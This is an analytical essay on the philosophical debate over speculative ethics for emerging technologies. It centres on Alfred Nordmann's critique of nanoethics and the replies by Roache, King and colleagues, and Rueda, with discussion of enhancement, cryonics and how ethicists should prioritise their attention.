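# Philosophical defenses of speculative ethics for emerging technologies

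## Nanoethics and the case against speculation

Speculative ethics is ethical reasoning about technologies that do not exist and may never exist. Examples include the questions of whether people would have a right to treatments that halt ageing, and who would own the output of a machine that could build anything from raw atoms. Philosophers have long asked such questions, and fiction explored them earlier still. They became a matter of professional dispute in the 2000s, when governments began to fund research on the social consequences of nanotechnology and much of that research concerned devices nobody knew how to make. In 2007 Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, argued that this work was wasteful and misleading. Other philosophers have since defended speculative ethics, often in response to points he raised.

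### Nanotechnology and the call for ethics

In *About Nanotechnology*, the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that size, familiar materials can become stronger, conduct better or react more readily than they do in bulk. Ferrari (2010) pointed out in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* that every branch of experimental science now handles matter with structure at this scale, so it is hard to find research that the definition excludes.

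Adam Keiper's *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007) distinguishes two very different undertakings called nanotechnology. The first is a branch of materials science. Its nanoscale materials were already in cosmetics, stain-resistant clothing and food containers, and the US government was spending around $1.4 billion a year on it. The second is molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's proposal to build objects atom by atom with tiny machines. Its supporters imagined a factory the size of a microwave oven that would turn raw material into laptops, and other machines that would repair cells inside the body. A tiny group of researchers worked on it using calculations and computer models, and it had received no federal research money.

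The best-known fear about molecular manufacturing is grey goo, in which self-copying machines escape control and turn the living world into more of themselves. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had outlined this worst case in the 1980s so that people enamoured of the benefits would also weigh the risks. He now called it an "obsolete distraction" because designs without self-copying machines had come to look simpler and more efficient.

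In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer (the Canadian bioethicist, not the Australian philosopher), searched the nanotechnology literature published since 1985 for work on ethics and social implications, and found very little. They wrote that ethics was lagging behind the rapidly advancing science, and that closing the gap immediately was the only way to avoid a moratorium on the use of nanomaterials. Many scholars responded, and six years later Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted a dedicated journal, at least ten monographs and collections, and more than a hundred papers and reports. Public money helped, because Congress had required by law that a portion of US nanotechnology funding go to societal and ethical concerns. These included speculative ones from the start, since the wording that Keiper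 quotes names the enhancement of human intelligence and artificial intelligence beyond human capacity.

Doubts about the new field arose almost as quickly. Some critics thought it had no subject of its own. Ferrari lists arguments from the field's supporters that Armin Grunwald, a German scholar of technology assessment, collected and rejected. One was that nanoethics must have something to study because so much money was going to it. Keiper complained that the field was premature. Bioethicists took up medicine and biology long after people had begun to practise them, whereas nanoethicists were debating the hypothetical effects of machines that might prove impossible. López (2004), in *Bridging the Gaps*, had already argued that writers on nanotechnology used narrative devices from science fiction to bridge the gap between what was technically possible and what they promised, and that this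 hampered critical analysis of the ethics. Nordmann shared these worries and developed them into arguments.

### Foreshortening the conditional

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objects to debates about technologies meant to remove human limits altogether, such as unlimited life extension or direct interfaces between minds and machines, which would need breakthroughs that he considers theoretically possible at best. He criticizes opponents and enthusiasts alike for discussing such technologies as though they were on their way. By contrast, he thinks the effects of spectacles, Viagra and cosmetic surgery, which people can have today, plainly deserve ethical and political attention.

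Nordmann calls the shift from "if this technology came about" to treating it as coming "foreshortening the conditional". A speaker starts with a possible development and ends with a consequence that demands attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. For example, someone might argue that if molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise our economies, or that if machines can interface directly with brains, we need to worry about the privacy of thoughts.

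Immortality is the clearest case. Nordmann considers it true and legitimate to say that if we could one day halt ageing and live for ever, we would have to ask whether denying people that treatment amounts to murder. Someone can agree with this and still believe that nobody will ever halt ageing. The claim describes a dilemma in an imagined situation without resolving it. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts that medical research can deliver immortality reasonably soon is an accomplice to murder.

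The treatment is hypothetical in the legitimate version of the claim. In the foreshortened version, research will deliver it unless people obstruct the work, and whether withholding it would be murder is no longer an open question. The accused changes from a person who has the treatment and withholds it to a sceptic about what laboratories can achieve. A disagreement about facts thus becomes a moral offence, and everyone has a duty to support the research, however remote the chance of success.

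Nordmann's example of this attitude is Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, who said he saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. De Grey accuses nobody in that remark, and Nordmann extrapolates the charge of complicity from it. A supporter of life extension could also argue, without any trickery, that even a small chance of saving a great many lives is worth some money. The supporter would then have to estimate how large the chance is and when it might be realized, since both matter to the argument, whereas foreshortening skips those estimates.

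Nordmann's complaint has two premises. The first is that a call to act now because of a future technology is only as good as the reasons for expecting that technology. The second is that speculative ethicists, in the cases he collects, give bad reasons or none. He concludes that we should not take their supposed foresight seriously. The first premise looks modest, although anyone who thinks an improbable disaster can justify precautions will ask how strong the reasons must be. The second generalises from examples that vary in quality.

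Some of Nordmann's examples are easy to criticize. When routine brain implants within 30 years seemed far-fetched, a *Guardian* journalist replied that this was among the more conservative prospects then under debate. The minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces are harder to dismiss. Paralysed patients with implanted electrodes could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute four years later, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann takes this as an appeal to Moore's Law, the computer industry's record of exponential growth, which enthusiasts extend to all technology. He replies that no existing trend leads from operating a device by concentration to the speech-like communication of thoughts. That is a fair warning about mind-reading, but the minutes, as he quotes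 them, mentioned only speed, and spelling could get much faster without anyone locating thoughts in the brain.

Another argument presents the imagined technology as a continuation of what people already do. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan described agriculture, plumbing and clothes as attempts to transcend our nature, which would make radical enhancement merely the next step. Nordmann answers that plumbing and railways adapt the world to the body's weakness and leave the body itself unchanged, just as a lever lets a weak person move a heavy object without making the person stronger. He calls this engineering *for* the body, as opposed to engineering *of* the body, and holds that all known technology is of the first kind. Expecting counter-examples, he limits the claim in a footnote to technology that he himself knows and understands. There he also groups vaccines with spectacles as engineering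 for the body, which is not obviously right, since vaccines make a lasting change to the immune system.

He also objects to shifting the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, philosophers then at Oxford, had suggested that much resistance to enhancement may come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. Nordmann notes that people who warn about global warming have to produce evidence, while people who decline to prepare for an unknowable future of enhanced minds must now prove they are unbiased. He compares this to creationists demanding equal standing on the grounds that evolutionary biologists lack absolute proof, and he makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's case for considering human-level machine intelligence.

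He traces several of these slides to a confusion between physical and technical possibility. A thing is physically possible if it does not contradict the laws of nature, and technically possible if human beings can build it. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in an official review of the US nanotechnology programme, shows how large the gap between the two can be. The committee granted that the technical arguments for molecular manufacturing use accepted scientific knowledge, but observed that researchers could model the necessary tools on a computer and not yet make them, and that knowing a structure is stable is not enough to know how to build it. Nobody could reliably predict how fast molecular factories would run, how often they would make errors or how much energy they would waste.

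The distinction between physical and technical possibility means we can't infer that someone will build a technology just because no physical law forbids it. But it gives us no reason to infer that no one will. The committee placed this kind of analysis in the tradition of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on exploring space by rocket and of studies of space elevators hung from carbon nanotube cables. Rockets have since reached space, but nobody has built a space elevator. A reader in 1903 who understood the distinction perfectly would still not have known whether Tsiolkovsky's proposal would be realized.

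Nordmann accepts some ways of looking ahead, and his model is the response to global warming. "If the trend continues, the Netherlands will be under water in a few decades" has the same if-then form as the sentences he attacks, but people responded by asking whether the trend was real, and then what might slow or stop it. The projection assumed no new human capability or scientific breakthrough, since the physical models treat the warming as a natural consequence of conditions that people have already created. Nordmann says nobody called for an ethics of life in a submerged world. The questions that mattered were about the present and the past, because only present conditions determine whether the "if" comes true, and foreshortening consists partly in skipping those questions.

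The contrast conflates a test of evidence with a view about what ethicists should then discuss, but one can accept the test without accepting the view. A country with excellent reasons to expect the loss of its coast has to settle in advance who will move and who will pay, and those are questions about life after the flood. Evidence can also improve. By Nordmann's own standard, an "if" that deserved no attention in 2007 may deserve it later, once people can point to a trend instead of assuming a breakthrough.

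### The scarcity of ethical concern

Suppose a writer avoids every slide described so far and says plainly that the technology is improbable. Nordmann still objects, because he regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that we must not squander on incredible futures. The objection is independent of the first, and it needs more premises than he spells out:

Premise 1: People have limited time, money and attention for ethical questions.

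Premise 2: Attention to incredible futures reduces the attention that present developments receive.

Premise 3: Some present developments need more ethical attention than they get.

Premise 4: Work on those developments would be worth more than the speculative work it replaced.

Conclusion: Ethicists should move their attention from incredible futures to present developments.

The 2007 paper is strongest on the third premise. While ethicists worried about machines that read thoughts, doctors were already using deep-brain stimulation to act on the brain. The technique helps patients with tremors or debilitating depression at the flick of a switch, and according to Nordmann it works by performing very small lobotomies. It influences mood as well as movement and raises the prospect of people living under remote control, even if they hold the control themselves. He also cites radio-frequency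 tags, which can turn ordinary surroundings into "smart environments", and new nanoscale materials, which he compares with plastics, one of the most consequential innovations of the twentieth century. He offers little support for the second and fourth premises beyond stating them.

The commentary that Nordmann wrote two years later with Arie Rip, a scholar of science and technology policy at the University of Twente, partly fills this gap. Nordmann and Rip respond to the editors' argument in a 2007 collection on nanoethics that scenarios of advanced nanotechnology merit consideration even if the technology is a remote possibility, because the disruption would be so great. The editors thought it better to raise a concern that proves irrelevant than to be caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this comparison leaves out opportunity cost, the value of the work people would have done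 on other questions. If a conference on thought-reading is wasted, the loss includes what the participants would have found out about something else, as well as the hire of the room.

Their first example is brain implants. Ethicists had taken considerable interest in the privacy problems that would arise if machines could routinely read thoughts from brain activity. But the brain is plastic. Many of its functions have no simple location, and after a device is implanted, other regions may take over the functions involved. Nobody understood the whole system of brain and device well enough to predict how such an implant would perform. The scenarios also depended on linguistics, cognitive psychology and neurophysiology advancing as quickly as sensor engineering, though those fields usually move much more slowly. Meanwhile, the nanoethics community mostly overlooked deep-brain stimulation, which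 could alter moods and even personalities.

Their other example is nanomedicine. Ethicists had asked what happens when doctors can diagnose diseases that they cannot treat. Nordmann and Rip object that more data about a patient do not improve diagnosis unless someone can connect the data causally with a disease, and work in genetics had already shown how hard that is. They thought ethicists had neglected remote monitoring of patients, which was likely to transform the relations between doctor, patient and hospital.

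Pairing the examples makes them more persuasive than a bare complaint about scarcity. A philosopher who writes about thought-reading implants could have written about deep-brain stimulation instead, so in that case the second premise has some plausibility. Still, two pairs do not establish how much present-day work speculation displaces in general. Nordmann and Rip say there are good reasons to think the opportunity costs too high, but they do not measure them, and whether speculation displaces other work is an empirical question. The fourth premise, which compares the worth of two inquiries, is also open to dispute, since someone could grant that attention is scarce and still think a speculative question the better use of it.

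### Imagining ourselves as other than we are

The last and most ambitious argument in Nordmann's 2007 paper concerns only human enhancement. To judge that enhanced human beings would be better than we are, we need some conception of what they would be. But Nordmann holds that it is "strictly speaking impossible to imagine ourselves as something other than we are", because we are always implicated in the perspective we take on ourselves. If he is right, the question of whether to become such beings has no intelligible content, and neither side of the enhancement debate can describe what it is arguing about.

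He asks whether a humanity with many more people like Mahatma Gandhi or Martin Luther King would be better. He says there is no vantage point from which to tell, and that a crowd of Gandhis and Kings might start fighting one another. People may wish they could play the piano like Glenn Gould, but there are familiar ways to pursue that, such as education and long immersion in music. A person who wants a technical substitute has to think of a human being as a bundle of functions rather than as a whole. Each function is then described in comparative terms, such as "stronger" or "happier", and the discussion turns to the sort of improvements that manufacturers seek in a product.

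In a related argument, Nordmann rejects as untenable four positions that someone might take in judging whatever the future will bring. The judge might measure the future against an eternal human nature, which Nordmann finds historically implausible, or against the way things are today, which by hypothesis will no longer hold. The judge might also tell future people what is good for them, which is paternalism, or refuse to judge and trust that they will have chosen sensibly.

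This is probably the weakest part of Nordmann's case. He says he is not developing it fully and refers readers to the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy for its most forceful statement. He also admits in a footnote that advocates of enhancement need not claim to imagine their future selves, since they may welcome an utterly surprising transformation as people welcome falling in love. A more serious problem is that many questions about enhancement do not require anyone to picture a new kind of being. We can ask whether it would be fair to the young if everybody lived another forty years without knowing what it is like to be 120. Nordmann would call that the engineer's view of a human being, one parameter at a time, and perhaps it is, but the question of fairness still makes sense. The argument also does not apply to molecular manufacturing, since a machine that builds laptops could change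 the world around us without changing us.

### What Nordmann recommends and what he allows

Nordmann describes two ways for ethicists to avoid this trouble. They can wait until a problem appears, as the toxicity of nanoparticles eventually did. Or they can study what is already present while a technology emerges: the researchers' honesty, their promises, the choice of what to fund, and the justice of spending public money that way. He adds vision assessment, an approach he takes from Grunwald, in which the ethicist asks why we should now accept a particular promise about the future, rather than what the future will bring. The ethicist examines how credible the claim is, whether the technology solves a problem that people acknowledge, and what the vision implies about the supposed defects of the present.

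Some biomedical research, for instance, treats human cells as factories whose broken machinery could be repaired. An ethicist can ask now how that picture affects our understanding of ourselves, without deciding whether repair robots will ever enter a cell. Focusing on present research also leaves people with a choice about the future. Drawing on Grunwald, Nordmann (2008) observes in *No Future for Nanotechnology?* that a perfect forecast would be useless if the future were fixed, and that people who must act have to suppose that they can shape technology. The physicist Richard Jones, who heard Nordmann present his case, highlighted the same point in *Against nanoethics* on Soft Machines, writing that early ethical debate makes a technology falsely seem inevitable, so people forget that they can influence it.

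In vision assessment, Nordmann wants the ethicist to judge visions by their likelihood, among other things. Yet he also says that a critic of life-extension research need not decide which scenario is more plausible, and that one sign of a reasonable extrapolation is that it underwrites research now receiving funds. Funding is a poor guide to likelihood. By that test, molecular manufacturing was outside the ethicist's concern in 2007 because no US agency was funding it, while an equally uncertain vision with agency funding would have qualified.

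The 2009 commentary is clearer on this point because it treats assessing likelihood as a separate task, which Nordmann and Rip call a reality check. They argue that policymakers, journalists and even nanoscientists share the ethicists' difficulty in knowing which predictions are plausible enough to merit reflection, and that few institutions hold anyone to account for the claims they make on behalf of nanotechnology. They want public discussion of the quality of promises, and suggest that ethicists start with how the media, university press offices and scientists represent the field. They also want ethicists to speak of nanotechnologies in the plural, since antibacterial surfaces and smaller semiconductors raise different questions, while "the next industrial revolution" raises no specific ones. A reality check also takes time and attention, and it requires close study of the speculative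 vision. So Nordmann and Rip want promises scrutinized before anyone reasons from them, but they do not tell ethicists to ignore visions of the future.

Nordmann also makes a concession that later defenders of speculative ethics could build on. Philosophers have always used improbable scenarios, such as Descartes's evil demon deceiving us about everything we perceive or, more recently, a brain kept alive in a vat. Philosophers, Nordmann writes, take such scenarios seriously enough to gain insights from them and to discover values that might guide decisions about the future, but "they do not take them seriously enough to believe them". Visions of enhancement can serve the same purpose. He thinks hardly any question is more revealing for self-understanding than whether you would choose your own body and mind if you could, and he is happy for people to dramatise it with immortality or with machines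 that obey thoughts. He also accepts public debate about molecular manufacturing as a backdrop for society to reflect on itself. But he rejects presenting such exercises as foresight.

The concession is in tension with his argument about unintelligibility. If we cannot imagine ourselves as other than we are, it is hard to see how we could answer the question about choosing a different body and mind, let alone learn from the answer. He might reply that the question reveals our present wishes, and that we can answer it without a coherent picture of the person we would become. That seems right, but defenders of enhancement ethics can say the same of many of the questions he dismisses.

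Nordmann also overlooks people who think a scenario is possible but unlikely, such as someone who gives a technology a one in twenty chance of arriving within a lifetime. He writes as though anyone who entertains a scenario must either suspend disbelief, as one does with a novel, or believe in it.

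## Roache's reply that value should decide what ethicists study

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher who worked on human enhancement at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a reply to Nordmann in the journal *NanoEthics* in 2008. She agreed that ethicists can waste their time, but argued that some issues that seem pressing today are distractions and that some future problems matter more. She therefore called speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not that leads them to current or likely issues. By "ethicists" she meant anyone whose job is to decide how to prepare for future science, which would include regulators and funders as well as philosophers.

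In 2011 three scholars at the University of Otago in New Zealand, King, Whitaker and Jones, in *Speculative Ethics*, gave the fullest critical response to Roache. They reconstruct her main argument like this:

Premise 1: Some speculative possibilities may be great harms or great goods.

Premise 2: We ought to find out which possibilities are harmful and which are beneficial, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the beneficial ones. Finding this out requires ethical analysis.

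Conclusion: We ought to give ethical consideration to future possibilities.

The second premise explains why Roache thought that a ban on speculation would leave science without ethical guidance. Engineers can work out whether a machine would function, but that doesn't tell them whether anyone should want it. If ethicists may discuss only what exists or is about to exist, scientists will choose their goals without them, and ethicists will be left to deal with the results. Roache also pointed out that a great deal of ordinary moral thinking consists of imagining possible events, judging them and choosing between them, and that many of those events never happen. She distinguished this from philosophers' thought experiments, which are meant to test our intuitions, not to describe what may happen.

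Some possibilities need more ethical analysis than others. People can tell without it that grey goo would be a disaster, but they don't know whether it could happen or how to prevent it. The premise is more convincing where people disagree about whether an outcome would be good, as they do about very long lives. Roache's argument therefore gives ethicists the most to do on human enhancement, the subject Nordmann most wanted them to leave alone.

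### What Roache does not answer

Roache replies to Nordmann's complaint that ethical concern is scarce and that speculation wastes it. She sets aside two of his other arguments: that speculative ethics makes scenarios look more probable than we have reason to believe, and that questions about radically altered human beings are unintelligible. She says that neither argument by itself makes a compelling case against speculation, and she doubts that the questions are unintelligible.

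Roache leaves out Nordmann's argument about unintelligibility, but it was his weakest, so little is lost. Leaving out inflated probabilities is more serious, because her own proposal needs an answer to that problem. Anyone who wants to direct attention to what is most valuable has to estimate what the attention will achieve, which depends partly on how likely the scenario is. If writers habitually treat "if" as "when" (Nordmann's foreshortening), a reader who follows Roache's advice will choose the wrong topics.

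Schick (2014) makes a more sweeping criticism in *Lessons for the Future?*, a doctoral dissertation on speculative bioethics. Schick says in a footnote that Roache misunderstood the problem. On this reading, Nordmann's main concern was a kind of ethical analysis in which people treat an imagined future as a real thing that already needs rules, not the waste of attention. Schick adds that Roache never distinguishes between criticising visions of the future, guiding them, and gaining insight from speculating about them.

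It seems unfair to say that Roache answered the wrong argument. Scarcity was a separate objection in Nordmann's paper and the main one in Nordmann and Rip's commentary, which cited Roache among the promoters of speculative ethics. Schick's other complaint is stronger, because someone can agree that ethicists should criticise a company's vision of brain implants without agreeing that a committee should start drafting rules for the implants.

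### Her examples

Roache argued that many of our most important projects began when people judged something to be a moral problem and then speculated about solutions. Doctors developed techniques for choosing which embryos to implant because genetic disorders cause suffering, and engineers are developing carbon capture because of global warming. King and colleagues object that genetic disorders and global warming are current problems, so even a critic of speculation can study them. They grant that finding a remedy may require speculation, and that without ethical evaluation scientists may spend resources on remedies that are morally troubling or less beneficial than others.

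In both examples, people start from an acknowledged problem and imagine a technology that would solve it. Nordmann objected to people who start from an imagined technology and look for the problems it would cause, so the examples defend a kind of speculation he hardly objected to. But the two kinds are hard to separate. Embryo selection addressed an existing problem and also raised new ones, such as which traits parents may select for. King and colleagues themselves find that a troublingly large part of the ethical writing on genetic testing of embryos presupposes a future in which parents can determine a child's genetic make-up.

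Roache also thought it a mistake to exclude possibilities that we know to be highly unlikely. She cited a lawsuit that sought to halt the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because it might create a black hole and destroy the earth. King and colleagues reply that this begs the question. The lawsuit shows that the plaintiffs took the threat seriously, but not that they were right to. King and colleagues compare the plaintiffs' case to what the philosopher Stephen Stich called a "Doomsday Argument", which would prohibit any activity with a non-zero chance of an immense catastrophe. By that standard chemists could never synthesise anything, since a new compound might conceivably set off a chain reaction that destroys the ozone layer.

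They are right about the plaintiffs. The comparison with Stich is weaker, because a Doomsday Argument is an argument for prohibition and Roache was asking only for consideration. Physicists can consider the claim about black holes, reject it, and still switch the machine on.

The other improbable outcome is the rescue of a child trapped in a cave, whom the available search team will very probably not find alive. Roache said that we may react with horror to the suggestion that the search isn't worth its cost, because we value the child's life so highly. King and colleagues reply that the fact that people mount such rescues doesn't show that they should. They add that the justification may have nothing to do with the chance of success, since parents might lose faith in a state they believed would abandon their children. They also argue that a rescue team can't go and build sewers in a poor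 country instead, so the example leaves out the choice ethicists face between uses of a resource.

To restore that choice, King and colleagues imagine several children lost in several caves, with too few rescuers to search them all at once. It then seems reasonable to start where the chances are best, but only because they have kept the value of each rescue the same. If the most dangerous cave held a whole school class, the rescuers might reasonably go there first. King and colleagues accept that highly valuable but improbable outcomes can make moral demands on us, and insist that we weigh them against other demands.

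Finally, Roache used antibiotic resistance to argue that a preference for current problems would be short-sighted. Bacteria might one day resist every antibiotic. She said this was not a current problem because doctors still had drugs that worked, so a rule favouring current problems could exclude it. King and colleagues reply that resistance was already killing people. A review of 31 studies published between 1980 and 2000 found that patients infected with the resistant bacterium MRSA were more likely to die than similar patients with a more treatable strain of the same species, even though the antibiotic vancomycin still worked against MRSA at the time. An alternative to antibiotics would help both current and future patients.

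This criticism of the example succeeds. But they add that we would be right to prepare for total resistance even if the work brought no benefit today, and that studying only current and imminent problems might leave us unprepared for serious harms. This concedes the principle Roache wanted the example to establish. It is less clear how far the concession helps her with nanotechnology. Doctors can observe resistance spreading from one drug to the next, so total resistance would continue a known trend, as would the flooding of the Netherlands in Nordmann's discussion of climate. Nobody could point to a similar trend towards molecular factories.

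### Choosing which futures to study

King and colleagues accept that some speculative possibilities may be very good or very bad. Their main objection is that finding out which ones deserve study would require someone to imagine and evaluate every possible future, however unlikely, which nobody could do. They think it more plausible that ethicists, who are scarce, should focus on the possibilities that are most morally significant and most likely to happen.

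They have found a gap in Roache's argument, which needs some way of selecting which future possibilities ethicists should consider. Few people will disagree if her conclusion is that some possibilities deserve consideration, but that doesn't help an ethicist decide what to work on next year. It would be absurd to conclude that all of them do.

Choosing topics by their value doesn't require evaluating every possibility first. A triage nurse spends a few minutes with each arrival and decides who should see a doctor soonest, without diagnosing anybody. An ethicist could ask similarly rough questions about a proposed topic. How many people would it affect, and how badly? Does anyone know of a mechanism by which it could happen? Could we do something useful now that we couldn't do later? Are others already working on it? With such questions, an ethicist can rule out whole classes of possibilities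 at once. For example, chemists know of no reason to expect a new compound to destroy the ozone layer by chain reaction, so no one needs to consider the compounds one at a time.

King and colleagues also need a rough first sort, because nobody can pick out the most significant and most likely possibilities from an infinite supply without a quick way to pass over the rest. If their objection defeated Roache's position, it would also defeat their own recommendation.

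Sorting topics by what experts think is likely would often go wrong. Scientists once believed that the adult nervous system could not replace any of its neurons, and in the 1980s they believed that cloning a mammal was impossible. An ethicist who followed expert opinion in 1984 would have put cloning aside, but a cloned sheep was born 12 years later. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. In 1999 Francis Collins, then head of the US institute for human genome research, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 who takes a battery of genetic tests and gets a preventive drug regimen to match. Anyone sorting topics in 1999 would have placed this near the top, but medicine had not achieved it by 2010. Ethicists should therefore spend little effort on the first sorting and repeat it when the evidence changes.

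King and colleagues think grey goo probably took attention that would have done far more good if it had gone to the toxicity of nanomaterials, but they also say that such a catastrophic threat seems to demand a response. Rough questions about the scale of the threat would not have ruled it out as a topic. Asking how it could come about would have been more useful, because once Drexler had concluded that manufacturers didn't need self-copying machines, governments could simply prohibit them. But engineers are better placed than ethicists to reach that conclusion, so ethicists should have passed the question to engineers early on.

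The reality checks that Nordmann and Rip wanted would help with this sorting, but Roache would also want to know how much is at stake. She warns that people's estimates of how likely an outcome is depend partly on whether they would welcome it, and on whether it is familiar and seems controllable. She also thinks that fads, prejudice and misconceptions affect their judgments about what will benefit society. These are good reasons to distrust any sorting, including hers, because an ethicist who tries to maximise value has to rely on the same judgments.

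### Cryonics and the just use of moral reflection

King and colleagues also make a moral case against speculative ethics. If moral reflection is scarce, as Nordmann held, one plausible way to distribute it is to maximise its benefit. Famine, exploitation and health inequalities are causing immense suffering now, while the benefit of reflecting on imaginary problems is unclear. People who reflect on imaginary problems at the expense of real ones therefore allow suffering to persist. King and colleagues call this a problem of distributive justice that ought to concern every moral philosopher.

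Their test case is cryonics, the practice of storing dead people, or only their heads, at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine will revive them. Companies cool the body below −120°C and aim for a glass-like state without ice crystals, which would damage the cells. Practitioners admitted that they couldn't achieve this throughout a human body. In the 1950s Audrey Smith revived some hamsters after freezing them at −5°C for 50 to 70 minutes, but the method failed when she froze them for longer. To revive a person, doctors would have to repair whatever caused the death and any damage from freezing, thaw the body safely, and restore both circulation and consciousness. Supporters answer every such difficulty by saying that patients can stay in storage until medicine solves it.

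The questions ethicists should ask about cryonics depend on whether it could work. If it is a very long medical procedure, they should ask whether patients can consent to something so poorly understood, what standard of care a frozen body is owed, and whether people should be able to undergo the procedure before legal death, when supporters say it would be more effective. If it is an expensive way to treat a corpse, they should ask whether the customers are being defrauded and how far anyone should respect wishes that can never come true. King and colleagues recognise that the choice between these descriptions may be a matter of life and death for the people in storage. They still suggest that ethicists estimate which description is more likely to be correct and study only that one, to avoid spending a great deal of time on events that may never happen.

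The suggestion is sensible, but it shows that some speculation is unavoidable. Whether a company is defrauding its customers today depends partly on whether revival has any chance of succeeding, so an ethicist can't answer the question without a view about future medicine. The ethicist doesn't, however, need a theory of the rights and duties of revived people.

Their argument from justice has a weaker foundation than their treatment of cryonics. They begin with maximising benefit but end with a charge of injustice, which is a different standard. *Ethics and health research priority setting*, a review of how funders choose between medical projects, points out that research on the genetics of cancer is more likely to help people with cancer than people with pneumonia. The choice of project therefore affects who benefits, and funders can ask whether that is fair. Research in ethics is much less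 closely tied to who benefits. Hungry people need food, money and peace, and it isn't obvious that another philosophical article about hunger would help them get these. The charge is more plausible where people lack ethical analysis, as when a hospital needs rules of consent for a new treatment.

Ethicists can also misallocate moral reflection without speculating. As evidence that moral reflection is scarce, King and colleagues report that bioethicists writing about stem cells were so preoccupied with the moral status of embryos that they neglected informed consent, the exploitation of women and the ownership of cell lines. That is a fair complaint, but researchers were already destroying embryos, so one current issue was crowding out others. Roache could cite the same case to support her claim that speculation is a red herring.

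King and colleagues' argument is stronger when they apply Roache's own standard to cryonics. If cryonics seems to deserve serious attention because prolonging individual lives is among our most important values, then we should also want to prolong lives elsewhere. Public health measures in poor countries are vastly more likely to succeed, so favouring cryonics over them would be irresponsible. This argument is persuasive and does not rely on a general rule against speculation. But it depends on the fact that cryonics promises a benefit to volunteers and poses no obvious threat to anyone else, which is not true of many other speculative topics.

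### Whether enhancement ethicists spend their time wrongly

Jon Rueda, a philosopher at the University of Granada, returned to the question of how ethicists divide their attention in a defence of human enhancement ethics, the field Nordmann had criticised most. In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) reports that publications on enhancement had grown more in recent decades than those on any other subject in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine. He also cites Hazem Zohny's observation that a Google Scholar search finds far more on "human enhancement" than on "poverty ethics" or "preventable disease ethics". The search is a poor measure, since people who write about the ethics of poverty seldom call it "poverty ethics", but the field's growth makes it fair to ask whether enhancement gets too much attention.

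One of the three objections Rueda considers is that present problems should come first. He replies that a problem's magnitude and intensity matter more than its date, and that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now. Enhancement might also make existing problems worse, for example by widening inequality or changing how armies fight. But the cancer comparison is too simple because it treats the future illness as certain. Nordmann would have no reason to object to preparing for something we knew was coming. Rueda acknowledges in a footnote that differences in certainty are a legitimate reason to prioritize one problem over another.

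He also discusses what he calls high-tech fetishism, the tendency to choose topics because they involve glamorous new technology. He finds this warning useful, but thinks it would be equally wrong to favour a social problem merely because it involves no technology. *Living apart together*, an article on bioethics and global inequality, gives reasons to take the warning more seriously. It describes a fashion cycle in which bioethicists move from dialysis and IVF to stem cells and face transplants, and tend to choose whatever funders currently support. If that is how they pick their subjects, the amount written about enhancement is weak evidence of its importance.

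The objection Rueda finds most challenging is that enhancement ethics takes scarce professional attention from higher priorities. He thinks there are probably more important problems than those of future enhancement, and he accepts that ethicists should therefore devote less attention to it, but he doesn't think they should ignore it altogether. Many bioethicists have worked on both enhancement and global health, he says, and careers are long. A long career does leave room for both, but an ethicist who spends a month on enhancement can't spend that month on vaccines.

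Rueda then offers four reasons to do this work and to fund it with public money. Academic freedom protects researchers who are curious about enhancement. The subject raises old questions about justice, identity and parental responsibility that ethicists already care about. Early ethical work costs little and can help society benefit from new technologies and avoid serious mistakes. The field has also improved its methods, and now relies less on invented cases and more on scientific evidence.

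Academic freedom is a good reason not to stop a philosopher from writing about enhancement, but it doesn't entitle the philosopher to a grant ahead of other applicants. Improving the methods makes the work more reliable but doesn't show that it is important. The best of the four reasons, the benefit of early work, is close to Roache's own argument, and it applies only where ethicists can influence what happens. Rueda therefore prefers anticipatory ethics for practical questions, because it uses scientific evidence and foresight to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to influence its development. He would keep speculative ethics mainly for theoretical work. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, warn that judging all bioethics by the same standard of impact may wrongly restrict the speculative kind.

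### What remains in dispute

The two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Roache acknowledged that some projects are unacceptably speculative and that many possibilities are too unlikely to be worth anyone's time. King and colleagues settle on what they call a middle ground, where speculative possibilities have a legitimate place but must compete with actual and imminent problems. They also endorse Roache's suggestion that we reflect on our most important values and how to maximise them. Nordmann and Rip wrote that ethics has to involve some speculation but asked for less of it, as does Rueda, who defends enhancement ethics.

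Some critics would settle the matter by separating speculation from applied ethics. Grunwald, the scholar of technology assessment whose work Nordmann drew on, later argued that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that someone first clarifies what we know about them. But he holds that such reflection can never count as applied ethics, and calls it explorative philosophy instead. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, similarly argues that unrealistic scenarios are harder to justify in applied ethics than in moral theory, and that they can do harm in applied ethics if they divert attention from urgent issues. The distinction might help a funder with a budget for applied ethics, but explorative philosophy still takes up philosophers' limited time.

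The remaining disagreement is over whether to start with a presumption in favour of current and imminent problems, which a speculative topic would have to overcome. King and colleagues want one, and Roache does not. In many cases this would make no difference, since an ethicist who weighs value carefully will already discount a benefit that may never arrive. The two approaches lead to different choices when a remote problem would be enormous, or when many people are already working on a present one.

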